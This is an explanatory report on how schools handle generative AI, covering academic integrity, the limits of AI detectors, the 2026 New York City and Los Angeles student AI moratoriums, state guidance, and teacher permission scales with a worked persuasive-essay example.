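# Generative AI in School Classrooms: Teacher-Led Use, Academic Integrity and the Limits of AI Detection

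## What schools must decide about generative AI

Generative AI is software, such as a chatbot, that produces new text, images or code on request. Schools began to make rules about it after OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT in January 2023, lifted the block that May, and restricted student use again in 2026. Making rules is difficult partly because students can use the same chatbot for very different purposes, such as having it explain the causes of a war or write their essay about them.

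### What a chatbot can do with an assignment

In England, for example, many students take A levels, which are subject qualifications, at about eighteen. The history A level includes a long essay that students write outside the exam hall. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), the guidance that the UK's exam boards jointly issue to schools, reproduces part of one board's mark scheme for this essay. Students earn marks for choosing relevant material, analysing the views in three chosen works and reaching a judgement on the question.

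A chatbot can help with each of those steps. It can summarise a chapter, propose an argument, draft the essay, supply quotations and references, and revise the result as often as the student asks. JCQ warns teachers that these tools will write at different levels of proficiency on request, so a student whose draft sounds too much like a lecturer can ask for plainer prose.

JCQ also describes two students who handed in history coursework of this kind. One said they had accidentally submitted a guideline for the essay, produced by ChatGPT, instead of their real work. The other had used ChatGPT to improve existing paragraphs and create new ones. The first student lost the whole qualification, and the second lost all marks for the coursework.

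Few studies directly compare chatbot essays with school students' essays. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) did so with four language models and a Korean writing rubric. The AI essay got the higher mark in 47 of 48 pairings across elementary, middle and high school. This evidence is limited because the study used only two student essays at each level and paired them repeatedly. The AI essays' average lead also narrowed, from about 25 points in elementary school to about 9 in high school. The models included GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which are well behind current ones, so a student today can probably get a better essay. But an essay with a high mark may still not be believable as a ten-year-old's work, and the study did not show that the models could write at the students' level.

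*Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) tested a range of models on assignment questions in Python programming and game theory rather than on essays, asking each question ten times. The models could generally solve the questions, and newer models did better on the harder game-theory ones. Confident wrong answers became less common but did not disappear. This pattern is relevant to schools even though these are not ordinary school subjects.

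According to *Artificial intelligence malpractice and assessment* (2026), an advice note from Ofqual, England's exams regulator, AI can produce extended writing, digital images, audio and code more easily than a live performance or a physical object. Long, unsupervised assignments also leave more room for AI misuse than short, supervised ones.

### The three decisions in a school's policy

A school has to decide whether to allow student-facing AI, meaning tools that students use themselves, and if so at what age and for which tasks. JCQ allows students to use AI in coursework if they acknowledge it properly, but they earn no credit for anything the AI did in their place. Ofqual notes that cutting off internet access to keep AI out can also stop students from showing the research skills that the assessment is meant to measure. In some qualifications, students have to show that they can use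 AI well.

If the answer is yes, the school must also decide how teachers will direct the use. Teacher-led use means that students use AI while a teacher sets the purpose, tool, limits and follow-up. For the history essay, a teacher might let the class ask a chatbot for objections to an argument, forbid it for drafting, and then have each student explain which objections were worth answering. Teachers also need to say what students must disclose about the tool they used, what they used it for and how they treated the output. JCQ asks for the name of the tool, the date, a saved copy of the questions and answers, and a short explanation of how the student used them.

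Finally, schools must decide what to do when a teacher suspects misuse. The *SLT briefing pack AI and coursework integrity*, written for senior leadership teams in English schools, tells teachers to start with a conversation, asking the student to explain their thinking and describe how they did the work. If doubts remain, the school follows its malpractice procedure. Under JCQ's rules, the school handles the case itself if the student has not yet signed a declaration that the work is their own. Once the student has signed, the school must report the case to the exam board. Penalties range from a warning to a ban on entering exams for a set period.

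Schools make this last decision without knowing how common misuse is. Ian Bauckham's *Letter to Exam Board CEOs* (2026), which he wrote as head of Ofqual, describes the number of detected AI cases as relatively low but reports significant concern among teachers about the real extent of misuse. The low number could mean that misuse is rare or that much of it goes undetected.

When a school leaves one decision unmade, it can cause problems with another. JCQ describes a business course in which the school had taught students about plagiarism but not specifically about AI tools. One student used ChatGPT for the later parts of the coursework, reasoning that this was no different from asking a teacher, whose help had been "too infrequent". The student still got zero for the affected parts. The reasoning was wrong under the rules, but understandable given that nobody had explained how they applied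 to AI.

### Plagiarism, unauthorised assistance and contract cheating

People often call undisclosed AI writing plagiarism. Whether the word fits depends on what it requires. Fishman (2009), in *"We know it when we see it" is not good enough*, proposed a definition with five elements, all of which must be present:

1. Someone uses words, ideas or work products.
2. These are "attributable to another identifiable person or source".
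3. The user does not credit that source.
4. The situation carries a legitimate expectation of original authorship.
5. The user gains some benefit or credit, which need not be money.

An essay copied from a classmate meets all five. An essay from a chatbot easily meets four, but the requirement of an identifiable source is harder to meet. A chatbot generates new wording for each request, so there is usually no earlier document that the student copied. Repeating the request will probably produce different sentences.

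Unauthorised assistance is a better description. It means help with assessed work, from a person or a tool, that the rules forbid or that the student fails to declare when the rules require it. The school has to establish what help the student had and what the assignment allowed, but it doesn't have to find an original text. The same chatbot paragraph can therefore be legitimate in one class and misconduct in the next. In one of JCQ's examples, an art student researched in their own language and put the material through DeepL, an AI translation tool, without acknowledging the tool. The exam board gave zero marks for the component, objecting to the undeclared tool and to the doubt it created about which ideas and understanding were the student's own.

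AI misuse differs from plagiarism in practice, although JCQ holds in its guidance that it "can be considered a form of plagiarism", because the student submits work that is not their own, and treats the chatbot as a source to acknowledge. JCQ's view has some merit. Fishman located the harm of plagiarism in a student claiming credit for work whose benefits they never gained, and Bauckham makes almost the same complaint about AI coursework. But for Fishman, naming the source turns plagiarism into normal scholarly practice, whereas naming the chatbot does not excuse a student who used one on an assignment that banned it. The proof required also differs, because a teacher who alleges plagiarism should be able to say where the passage came from, and AI text normally has no source the teacher can identify.

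Contract cheating, narrowly defined, is paying someone else to do the work. Clarke and Lancaster coined the term in 2006, and most of the research on it concerns universities. The *Good Practice Note* (2026) from TEQSA, Australia's higher education regulator, uses the term more broadly to include unpaid work by friends or relatives. Estimates of how common it is depend heavily on the definition. TEQSA cites two reviews in which about 3.5% of students admitted to paying for assignments, and larger surveys with estimates of 7% to 12% when file-sharing sites and informal help are included.

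Like a purchased essay, AI writing is new text that matches nothing on file. Unlike a purchased essay, it involves no second person who could confess, and often no payment. It is also hard to buy an essay by mistake, while a student who asks a chatbot to tidy a paragraph may not know that the teacher would object. The term "unauthorised assistance" covers both innocent and deliberate cases.

### Text matching and AI detection

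AI detectors work differently from the software that schools had for checking students' work before chatbots arrived, and they produce a different sort of evidence.

Text-matching software finds passages in a submission that also appear in existing sources. A common method splits the submission into short, overlapping runs of words and converts each run into a compact code, or fingerprint. The program looks up these fingerprints in an index of other documents and reports the places where enough of them match. Turnitin, a company that sells such software, compares each paper with earlier student papers, journals and other publications, and billions of web pages.

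The resulting similarity score is the share of the paper that matches something in the collection. Turnitin says this is not a plagiarism score. Properly cited quotations, bibliographies and stock phrases can all raise it. The method also misses careful paraphrases and anything copied from outside the collection. But each match comes with a source, so the teacher, the student and anyone hearing an appeal can compare it with the essay and see whether the student copied sentences without quotation marks.

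An AI detector is a program that estimates from the wording of a text, often from how predictable the words are, whether AI produced it. Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* describes the output as a percentage with highlighted passages, separate from the similarity score. A result of 40% means that the software classed about 40% of the eligible prose as likely AI writing, though it is easily misread as a 40% chance that the student cheated. The highlights resemble those in a similarity report, but they do not point to a matching source. If a student denies the result, neither the student nor the teacher can settle the dispute by checking the text against a source.

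Turnitin's AI detector needs at least 300 words of continuous prose and does not work reliably on poetry, code or bullet points. It shows no figure for results from 1% to 19%, where mistakes are more common. Turnitin tells teachers not to use a result as the sole basis for action against a student, and Ofqual gives exam boards similar advice about detection tools generally.

Teachers can sometimes find checkable evidence elsewhere, such as in a student's notes. In a criminology assessment that JCQ describes, students could bring their own notes into the room. A teacher thought one section of a student's answer did not fit the rest, compared it with the notes and found that the student had copied them word for word. A detector then indicated AI writing, and the student confirmed using an AI tool for that part of the notes. Anyone could verify the match between the notes and the answer, but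 the detector's result was still an estimate, and the student's admission did more than that result to settle the case.

Detectors make two kinds of error. To see how to count them, suppose a school checks 100 essays, 80 written by students and 20 by a chatbot.

| | Detector flags the essay | Detector does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| AI-written | 15 | 5 | 20 |

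The 4 human essays that the detector labeled as AI writing are false positives, and the 5 AI essays that it labeled as human writing are false negatives. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written texts that the detector labels as AI writing, which here is 4 out of 80, or 5%.

The chance that a flagged student is innocent is a separate figure, about 21%, because students wrote 4 of the 19 essays the detector flagged. It depends on both the detector and the base rate, which is the share of all the essays that are AI-written. A teacher with a real class set is in a worse position than the table suggests, because the teacher can see which essays the detector flagged but doesn't know whether a student or AI wrote them.

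### What different kinds of evidence can answer

Laws, guidance and district policies set out what schools must do or what officials advise, but they can't show that a rule works. The best evidence on learning comes from experiments that give AI to some students and not to others, especially if the researchers later test everyone without it. Surveys show what students and teachers say they do, and usage records show what people typed into a particular product, but neither shows much about what anyone learned.

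There are also several kinds of evidence on detection. Mathematical work covers what any program could infer from a finished text under certain assumptions. Tests on texts of known origin measure how often particular detectors err, but their results go out of date quickly as the models change. Contested cases show how schools, exam boards and courts treat a detector's score once a student disputes it, but they cannot give an error rate, since most accusations never become public. Trials of supervised work, oral questioning and process evidence, such as drafts and version histories, examine whether a school can find out what a student knows without guessing who wrote the prose. Much of the research on cheating and detection comes from universities, so it needs care when applied to a twelve-year-old's homework.

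## What laws, state guidance and district rules require

Policymakers have had little research to draw on when writing rules for AI in schools. Justin Reich, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who hosts a podcast about AI in schools, said in Chalkbeat's September 2026 review of American guidance, *States urge schools to use AI, but leave teachers on their own*, that "there's no evidence-based policy."

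In the United States, many of the detailed rules come from school districts, the local bodies that run public schools. The two largest districts, New York City and Los Angeles, have each reversed their AI policies twice since 2022.

### From blocking ChatGPT to the 2026 moratoriums

Los Angeles banned ChatGPT in December 2022, within weeks of its release. New York blocked it on district devices and networks in January 2023, and Seattle, Baltimore and Oakland soon imposed similar restrictions, according to *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026). These early bans targeted a single product, at a time when schools could still think of generative AI as one website.

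These restrictions did not last. By May 2023 David Banks, then New York's schools chancellor, was ready to "embrace" ChatGPT's potential. That August the Los Angeles superintendent, Alberto Carvalho, said his district was looking into a more permissive policy. A district spokesperson told the trade publication K-12 Dive that Los Angeles later let students aged 13 and over use approved AI tools once they had completed digital citizenship lessons and reviewed the district's responsible-use policy. In March 2024 the district launched its own AI-assisted learning platform, Ed.

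New York took longer to replace its ban. Preliminary citywide guidelines came out in March 2026, nearly three years after the ban ended, and some schools wrote their own policies while they waited, according to Chalkbeat's *NYC releases guidelines for AI in schools*. The draft used a traffic-light system to rate the risk of different uses. It set no limits by grade level and put almost all student use under the yellow light, which in practice left the decision to individual teachers. The rules for staff were firmer. Teachers could use AI to generate lesson ideas, but never to decide a grade or a punishment, according to The Star's *In NYC classes, teachers can use AI to plan* (2026).

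In the announcement from New York City Public Schools (2026), Thomas Sheppard, a parent representative who had worked with the district on data privacy, called the draft guidance an important milestone. But he also said of the technology that "we as a community do not fully understand how it works".

Many parents wanted a ban instead. Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that more than half of the City Council had signed a letter asking the city to halt the expansion of AI in classrooms. In June the current chancellor, Kamar Samuels, conceded that the draft had "missed the mark" and shelved it. In July the district told principals to stop buying software until a new policy was ready. The new policy came out on 2 September, eight days before the school year started.

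### New York City's rule for 2026–27

New York City's new one-year moratorium bars student-facing generative AI from 2-K, the city's classes for two-year-olds, through eighth grade, when students are about 13 or 14. It affects nearly 600,000 students, or two-thirds of enrolment, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). The moratorium covers any software that includes student-facing generative AI, not only chatbots. Companion chatbots, which imitate a friend or partner, are banned in every grade.

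New York City Public Schools gives high school students limited, supervised use of AI. The district's policy page, *A Note from Chancellor Samuels*, requires all high school students to complete two 45-minute lessons on how AI works, privacy and bias, and appropriate uses in school. Some can also join one of five pilots, each built around a district-approved tool.

| Pilot | What students do | Expected time per student |
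|---|---|---|
| Quill | Close reading and use of evidence in English classes | 15 minutes a week |
| Edia | Maths practice with step-by-step coaching | 20 minutes a week, never as homework |
| Brisk Teaching | Guided practice on texts or videos the teacher has chosen | 20–40 minutes a week |
| Playlab | Assignment-specific apps, and checking AI output for bias and reasoning | 45 minutes a week, two assignments a term |
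| Intel AI-Ready Schools | Semester-long projects that apply AI to a community problem | One class period a week |

The city caps the pilots at 50,000 students and five classes per high school. A trained educator must supervise directly, and no student may be in more than one pilot. A student in the Quill pilot would use the tool for roughly nine hours over a full school year. This is a strict form of teacher-led use because the district chooses the tool and the amount of time before the teacher sets the task.

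The policy exempts assistive technology included in the individual plans of students with disabilities, tools that English learners need, and career courses such as computer science. Staff may keep using AI for planning and administration if the tool has passed the district's privacy review. They may not use it to grade work, monitor behaviour, or decide on a student's placement, promotion or graduation. The Technology in Schools Coalition, a new advisory group of students, parents, educators and outside experts, will recommend a longer-term policy in April 2027.

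Chalkbeat's *NYC's new school AI ban explained* (2026) reported that, when the city announced the moratorium, officials said they were disabling AI features in 38 programs already in use but did not name the programs. It also reported that officials had earlier admitted to having little hard data on how much AI the schools were using. Without that baseline, it will be hard to say in April what the moratorium changed. The pilots may not help much either. The district describes its evaluation plan for them as "limited", and because high schools apply to take part, the pilot classes may differ from other classes before they start using the software.

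The policy page also sets no procedure for a teacher who suspects that a student has handed in AI writing. It establishes who may use AI at school and, largely, who directs that use, but it leaves schools to deal with unauthorised assistance.

### Los Angeles's rule for 2026–27

On the same day, Los Angeles blocked generative AI for students in every grade. Senior administrators acted on their own authority, in the spirit of a June school board vote to limit screen time. Board members learned of the moratorium at the first meeting of a committee set up to recommend an AI policy (LAUSD, *Generative AI Ad Hoc Committee*, 2026). Kelly Gonez, who chairs the committee, had thought the old policy for students aged 13 and over was still in force. Her colleague Nick Melvoin did not oppose the moratorium but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board" (Blume, *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium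 on Student AI Use*, 2026).

The block applies to district-owned laptops and tablets and affects an estimated 378,000 students. On Chromebooks, Lightspeed filtering software stops students from opening any website or app that it categorises as an AI tool, and the district has a comparable system for tablets. The filter also works on a student's own computer if the student signs in with a district profile. Otherwise, as Dale (2026) reported for the public radio station LAist, nothing prevents students from using AI for schoolwork on a personal device. Teachers may still use AI on district equipment.

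There are no pilots and no list of approved student tools. It is a little unclear how long the pause will last. Officials told the committee that AI would be unavailable "until further notice", while the district's spokesperson described a restriction for the 2026–27 school year. The committee is due to make its recommendations to the full board by the end of that year, and Gonez does not expect the pause to be permanent.

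Los Angeles restricted AI in every grade, so the claim in New York's announcement that its policy is the broadest in the nation is doubtful if breadth means the number of grades covered. New York's rule does cover more ordinary software, because it applies to AI features wherever they appear, whereas a web filter mainly blocks sites and apps already classified as AI tools.

### When AI comes built into other software

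The difference matters because students no longer have to visit a chatbot to encounter generative AI. Search engines put AI summaries above their results, and presentation and graphics programs use AI to suggest layouts. Translation and read-aloud tools may depend on it too. Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, said in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026) that turning AI off for whole schools is very difficult and perhaps impossible. He thinks districts that announce a ban probably mean they are switching off chatbots and tools that write essays or solve problems for students. He expects odd cases to keep arising in which someone finds AI in a product that the policy's writers never considered.

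Los Angeles at first told students not to interact with the AI summaries in search results. This instruction is hard to follow because the summary is at the top of the page, and students have often read it before deciding to ignore it.

In August 2026, Google opened the Gemini chatbot tab in Google Classroom, a widely used platform for setting and collecting work, to students of all ages, having previously limited it to users aged 18 and over. The change applied only to districts that had already given students access to Gemini, but Education Week (2026) reported that schools had little time to work out how to restrict or monitor the tab.

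In November Google announced that from January 2027 schools will have to choose between Search with AI and no Search. Search will be off for school students until a district turns it on. A district can turn on Search and keep the separate Gemini app off, but AI Overviews and AI Mode, the features that summarise results and answer follow-up questions, will stay in Search, according to LA School Report's *New AI ‘Ultimatum’ Sparks Concern Over Google’s Power in California Schools*. Google says educators asked for more control and that the school version will default to "Guided Learning", which takes students through a problem in steps instead of giving a quick answer.

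Gonez called the announcement a "very cynical effort to really hold school districts hostage". CBS News' *Google to end search access for schools that block its AI tools* reported that critics, including New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, accused Google of pressuring schools to use AI. By late November Los Angeles was blocking the AI features in Search, reportedly with a third-party app, according to Merod's *How are schools responding to Google’s AI Search controversy?* (2026). The district again made no formal announcement, and a parent leader who had praised the September moratorium told the Associated Press that the move had surprised families (PBS News, *As Google threatens to cut schools' search access, Los Angeles blocks AI*, 2026).

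The problem is harder for New York because its rule bars software with student-facing generative AI through eighth grade, and search with AI summaries appears to fall under that rule. Unless the city can remove the summaries or makes an exception, it may have to do without Google Search in those grades. A vendor's product decision can therefore undo part of a district's policy, or at least make the policy much harder to keep.

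### What states require and recommend

State governments have mostly avoided decisions of this kind. Chalkbeat counted at least 13 states with laws about AI in education. The laws most often require a state agency or the districts to write guidance, which leaves the hard choices to them. The District of Columbia and at least 37 states had published recommendations, ranging from short web pages to a 400-page document in Illinois. New York was among the states that had published none.

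These documents usually define types of AI, say that people must stay in charge of its use, and link to outside resources, some of which AI companies helped to fund or develop. They often cover academic integrity in a page or a few paragraphs and give more space to AI literacy and ways teachers can save time. Paige Wyatt, a former high school English teacher, told Chalkbeat that administrators talked a lot about using AI to generate lesson plans. She paid for detection tools herself and never got the help she wanted with cheating.

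Guidance on AI detectors is more consistent. More than a third of states urge schools not to rely on them alone, citing studies in which detectors proved ineffective and flagged students' genuine writing. Half of the ten largest districts go further and explicitly discourage using them, though they stop short of switching detectors off, as some universities have. Under the states' advice, a teacher may still run an essay through a detector as long as other evidence supports the accusation. But many of these states offer little other guidance, so the teacher has to work out what that evidence should be.

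California's guidance is fairly typical of what states publish. The California Department of Education offers local school boards a model policy whose first principle covers plagiarism and citation and calls for open disclosure of AI use. A board that adopts the policy acknowledges that AI can widen access to information and support teachers, but can also undermine integrity, privacy, equity and well-being. The state supplements its acceptable-use policy with a list of questions about integrity for districts to consider. Charles Logan, a former teacher who works at a technology laboratory at Northwestern University, complained to LAist that California's guidelines do not clearly explain how teachers and parents can opt out of the technology. Mark Johnson of Code.org, a group that promotes computer science teaching, praised the guidelines but wanted the state to make AI proficiency a graduation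 requirement.

The Utah State Board of Education arranged with Google to make Gemini for Education available to the state's roughly 680,000 students and 28,000 educators from 2026–27. Local education agencies keep full discretion over whether to use it, so a Utah district could legally end up with the same classroom rule as Los Angeles.

In an August 2026 letter, the US Department of Education warned against confusing educational technology with consumer technology, but said that limits on devices in schools are ultimately a local matter.

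### A code of conduct in Manassas

Sara Brescia, a school board member in Manassas City, a small district in northern Virginia, proposed adding AI misuse to the student code of conduct. Under her proposal, students could use AI only with a teacher's permission, would have to cite it, and could not pass off AI-generated content as their own. Punishments would go up to expulsion.

The board voted the proposal down in late July 2026. Lisa Stevens, a board member who is also a teacher, worried that it would burden teachers without giving them any tools to identify AI-generated work. Brescia doubted that such tools were much use, but thought leaving the rules as they were would be worse: "We have the student code of conduct that says nothing."

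Both members had a point, and they were partly addressing different purposes of a rule. Stevens was concerned with proof. A ban that teachers can't enforce reliably may punish careless students and miss skilful ones, and with expulsion as a possible penalty, a mistake could do serious harm. But students also use rules to learn what they may do. When a code doesn't mention AI, a student can sincerely misjudge what is allowed, as the business student in JCQ's example did. The board could have kept the requirements for permission and citation, reduced the maximum penalty, and set out what a teacher must do before making an accusation, none of which requires a working detector.

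### Privacy and age limits

American schools' firm obligations come from privacy law. New York State's Education Law 2-d requires every company that handles student data for a district to sign an agreement on how it will use the data, explain what it collects and how it protects it, and meet recognised security standards. New York City checks these requirements before a tool reaches a classroom. Under federal law, the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act lets families see and protect a child's education records, and the Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule covers personal information online services collect from children under 13.

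City approval of a classroom tool does not yet mean that anyone has checked whether students learn from it. The mayor's office announced an "exhaustive review" of all classroom technology that would include evidence on learning design and instructional impact. According to the district's policy page, however, the current process covers privacy and security, while the district is committed to building the capacity to assess bias, equity and instructional effectiveness.

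Age limits differ between companies and school districts. According to Axios' *Confusing school AI policies leave families guessing* (2025), in August 2025 OpenAI did not allow children under 13 to use ChatGPT and required a parent's permission up to 18, while Anthropic limited Claude to adults. Los Angeles's old policy also set the minimum age at 13. New York's moratorium goes by grade instead, so it covers a 14-year-old in eighth grade but not one in ninth. A company's terms are only a minimum condition for a school, because they determine whether a child may have an account, not whether using it is a good idea in a history lesson.

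### Rules in other countries

National governments can set limits for all schools at once, but not all have wanted to. Guidance from England's Department for Education, updated in 2025, lets schools decide on student use as long as they comply with data protection and child safety law. The department wants students to use generative AI only with safeguards such as close supervision and filtering. England's more detailed rules come from JCQ and cover acknowledging AI in coursework and handling suspected misuse. New York's policy is nearly the reverse, since it is precise about grades and minutes but has no equivalent procedure for disputed work.

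China's Ministry of Education set limits by stage of schooling in May 2025. Primary students may not use open-ended content generation on their own, though teachers can use it with them in class. Lower-secondary students may explore how the tools produce their answers, and upper-secondary students may use them more freely in inquiry projects. The ministry also told students not to hand in AI output directly as homework. As in New York, the limits loosen as students get older, but China's guidelines give teachers more room to use AI in lessons with young children.

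Estonia has moved towards wider access. Its national AI Leap programme began with upper-secondary students in September 2025. It gives them AI tools and trains their teachers.

In 2023 UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, issued a nonbinding recommendation that children be at least 13 before they have independent conversations with a chatbot. It noted that many people considered this too young and wanted 16. Of these systems, only China's restricts primary students nearly as much as the two American districts do, and none keeps AI from 16-year-olds the way Los Angeles does on its devices.

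### The case for a pause and the case for guided access

Supporters of a pause mostly argue that schools should not try AI tools out on children until someone can show what the benefit is. Anya Meksin of Schools Beyond Screens, the parents' group that campaigned in Los Angeles, told LAist that the district should start again from "the foundational question of what is the benefit of these tools in education". Michael Mulgrew, president of New York's teachers' union, similarly wants schools to avoid new products until someone has vetted them properly. Supporters can also point to a January 2026 Brookings Institution study, based on interviews in 50 countries, which concluded that the risks of AI in classrooms currently outweigh the benefits, although interviews can't measure how much students learned.

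A second argument is more about childhood than AI's record. Mamdani said that children need to "wrestle with tough problems on their own" and to build relationships with teachers and classmates. On this view, even an accurate, well-behaved AI tutor could do harm by doing the part of the work the child was supposed to struggle with. The argument is more plausible for a seven-year-old learning to write than for a seventeen-year-old revising chemistry, and New York's policy roughly follows that distinction.

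New York's AI Moratorium Coalition, which includes teachers, students and parents, rejects the line. It wanted a complete two-year moratorium and still objects to the high school pilots, the light restrictions on staff and the lack of measures for judging tools. Martina Meijer, a fourth-grade teacher in the same teachers' union caucus as a coalition member, thinks teenagers need protection more urgently because some use chatbots as a substitute for therapy. That worry is serious, but it applies mainly to general-purpose and companion chatbots, and less to fifteen minutes a week with a reading exercise.

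Some campaigners also see a ban as a bargaining tool. Kelly Clancy, who leads a New York parents' group, argues that restrictions push companies to remove the worst features from their products. Google's November announcement is mixed evidence for this. The company made step-by-step help the default in school searches, but it also threatened to withdraw Search from schools that wanted no AI in it.

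Supporters of guided access point out that students already use AI. John King, a former US education secretary who now runs New York's state university system, said that schools can't just hope it will pass. Many educators told Axios that there is no way to stop children from using ChatGPT on their own devices, which the Los Angeles filter doesn't cover. Under either city's rule, a student with a phone can still have a chatbot write an essay at home. If only school would have taught that student to question a chatbot's answers, a ban means the student keeps using AI without that guidance. Julie Samuels, who heads the industry group Tech:NYC and sits on New York City's task force, supported the city's caution but wanted high schoolers to have more than an hour a week with career-readiness tools.

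The objection that students can still use AI at home is very strong if the pause is meant to stop AI-written homework, since the ban doesn't apply where students do homework, but much weaker if the aim is to protect what happens in the classroom. A school can keep chatbots out of a reading lesson for the same reason that it keeps television out, whatever children do in the evening. Schools can also teach students about AI without giving every student an account. New York's two literacy lessons attempt this, although ninety minutes is not much time.

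District-wide rules can also fairly be criticised for their scale. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown University professor who studies technology and families, favours restrictions because AI's effects on students are largely untested and its use of data threatens their privacy. But she would rather schools or communities set them than a district with hundreds of thousands of students, whose families want different things. Los Angeles is especially open to this criticism because its administrators imposed one rule on every grade before the elected board had discussed it. EdSource's *Should LAUSD restrict generative AI?* (2026) found experts and students divided over the rule.

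The case for a pause is strongest if districts use the time to gather evidence. Los Angeles restricted all its students at once, so it has no similar students with access to compare them with. It can record how long students spend on each app, to the second, but it cannot determine from those records whether they write or reason better than they would have with AI.

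## How guidance tells teachers to structure students' use of AI

Where a district allows student-facing AI, the teacher still has to decide what students may do with it on each assignment. Plenty of advice exists, and much of it agrees, but it rests mostly on the judgement of experienced people, not on trials. *A Guide to AI in Schools* (Smith, Dukes and colleagues, 2025), from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, draws on more than 90 interviews with teachers, administrators and students. In the preface, Justin Reich calls its advice a set of hypotheses, and the team deliberately chose ones that conflict. He suggests that teachers try a rule for one unit or one semester and tell students that it may change.

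### Planning a single assignment

Teachers should begin with the skill students need to learn. In Bethlehem Schools' *AI Usage Scale DETAIL* (2026), a district guide for teachers, the key question is which thinking students should do themselves. If an English class is practising how to pick evidence from an unfamiliar passage, a chatbot that picks the evidence does the whole exercise for them. But a chatbot can supply an argument for a history class that is practising how to judge one, and students can check it for bias, missing context and factual errors.

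The teacher then decides which parts of the task students may use AI for. The rules have to be specific, because "help with ideas" could mean a list of topics or a finished thesis statement. Bethlehem Schools warns that vagueness about brainstorming is the most common cause of misuse, though it gives no figures. In its English example, students may ask AI for several possible thesis statements but must choose or revise one on their own.

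Using one approved tool for the whole class takes care of privacy checks and makes the task fairer, because otherwise students whose families pay for a stronger model get better help. TeachAI's *Sample Guidance*, a template that school systems can adapt, includes a commitment to give all students the tool whenever an assignment permits AI.

The teacher shows students what good use of AI looks like before they start. *Implementing AI* (2024), from Washington State's education agency (OSPI), recommends that every use of AI start with human inquiry and end with human reflection. A teacher could model this by stating a position, questioning the chatbot in front of the class and judging its replies aloud.

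Students disclose how they used AI when they hand in the work. They are responsible for its accuracy, so they must check any fact or quotation the chatbot supplied. The last step is a discussion, in class or in writing. Bethlehem Schools suggests that students who used AI to revise an essay explain which changes they accepted and which they rejected. The district considers an assignment badly designed if it never requires students to evaluate the AI's output.

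These steps are close to how a careful teacher would introduce any new tool, which is a reason to take them seriously. A trial comparing classes that followed them with classes that did not would provide much stronger evidence.

### The AI Assessment Scale

Many schools turn the decision about which parts AI may touch into a permission scale, a set of labelled levels stating how much AI help an assignment allows. One of the most widely used is the AI Assessment Scale. Leon Furze, a former secondary school teacher, published the idea on his blog in March 2023, and Mike Perkins, Jasper Roe and Jason MacVaugh worked with him to adapt it for British University Vietnam. Perkins, Furze and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale*, give the current version, which has five levels:

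1. **No AI.** Students work without AI in a controlled environment and rely on what they already know and can do.
2. **AI Planning.** Students may use AI for brainstorming, outlining and early research. The finished work should show how they developed those ideas.
3. **AI Collaboration.** Students may also use AI to draft, get feedback and refine. They must "critically evaluate and modify" whatever they use.
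4. **Full AI.** Students may use AI for any part of the task. They have to direct it towards the assignment's goals and show critical thinking.
5. **AI Exploration.** Students use AI creatively to solve a problem, and may design the task together with the teacher.

Perkins, Roe and Furze (2024), in *The AI Assessment Scale Revisited*, illustrate the levels with examples that combine their own experience with teachers' reports. At Level 2, film students use AI to plan a storyboard, because the teacher can judge their understanding of shot sequence and pace whether or not they use AI. At Level 3, science students use AI to help write up an experiment they have already done themselves. In both cases the teacher first shows students how to use the tools. Level 5 is mainly for advanced university work or ambitious independent projects in the last years of school.

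A higher level is not meant to be better. The later version uses neutral colours instead of the first version's red, amber and green because red suggested a ban and green suggested approval.

They also changed what some levels allow. In the first version, Level 3 let students use AI only to edit their own work, and they had to attach the original in an appendix. The revision dropped the appendix because nobody could reliably verify that the original was free of AI. The current Level 3 allows AI drafting, so a school that says "Level 3" needs to say which version it means.

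The current instructions to students also don't mention disclosure at any level, though the first version required students to cite AI content at Level 4. Teachers who use the current wording have to add a disclosure rule themselves.

### Traffic lights and district scales

North Carolina's state guidance of January 2024 combined the two designs in one chart. Education Week described five levels, numbered 0 to 4 and coloured red, yellow or green. Level 0, in red, was for assignments that students complete without AI. The chart rated whole assignments, unlike New York City's shelved draft.

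Three colours are easy to remember, and Perkins and colleagues accept that they may suit younger students and closely supervised classes. The main problem is yellow, which can cover anything from asking a chatbot to suggest a title to having it rewrite a page, so a student who sees only the colour doesn't know how much help is allowed.

Baltimore's scale also has five levels. According to the news site Technical.ly, Level 1 bars AI completely, while Level 5 lets students use it freely with personal oversight if they cite the tool and link any chats to their work. This disclosure rule is stricter than the one at the top level of the first AI Assessment Scale, where students didn't have to say which content came from AI. Teachers can read what the student asked for and what the AI produced, but only in the chats that the student chose to link.

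Bethlehem Schools reduced the scale to four levels. Its Level 2, "AI Enhanced", covers two different activities: having AI improve a student's own draft, and having students criticise something AI produced. A teacher who writes only "Level 2" on an essay assignment has not told students which of these to do. The district's guide dates from February 2026 but still uses level names from the scale's 2023 version, which Furze has asked schools not to keep using without a review.

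### One persuasive essay at five levels

Suppose a ninth-grade English class (students about 14 or 15 years old) has to write a persuasive essay on whether the school day should start later, and the district lets students use an approved chatbot. The teacher could word the assignment in these ways.

| Level | Instruction to students | Sample disclosure | What would break the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
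| 1. No AI | Write the essay by hand in class, using the two articles provided. Do not use AI. | "I used the two articles and no AI." | Looking at a chatbot on a phone, or copying out a paragraph that AI wrote beforehand |
| 2. AI Planning | Use the chatbot to collect arguments and plan an outline. Write every sentence yourself and hand in the outline. | "I asked for arguments against a later start. I used the one about bus timetables and found my own evidence." | Asking the chatbot to write or reword any part of the essay |
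| 3. AI Collaboration | You may ask for draft passages and feedback. Check and change what you use, and list two suggestions you rejected. | "The chatbot drafted paragraph two. I cut its claim about exam results because I couldn't find a source." | Handing in a draft unchanged, or keeping a claim without checking it |
| 4. Full AI | Use the chatbot for any part of the essay. Write a one-page commentary in class on how you directed it. | "The chatbot wrote three versions from my outline. I chose the second and changed the order. The whole chat is linked." | Leaving out part of the chat, or using AI for the commentary |
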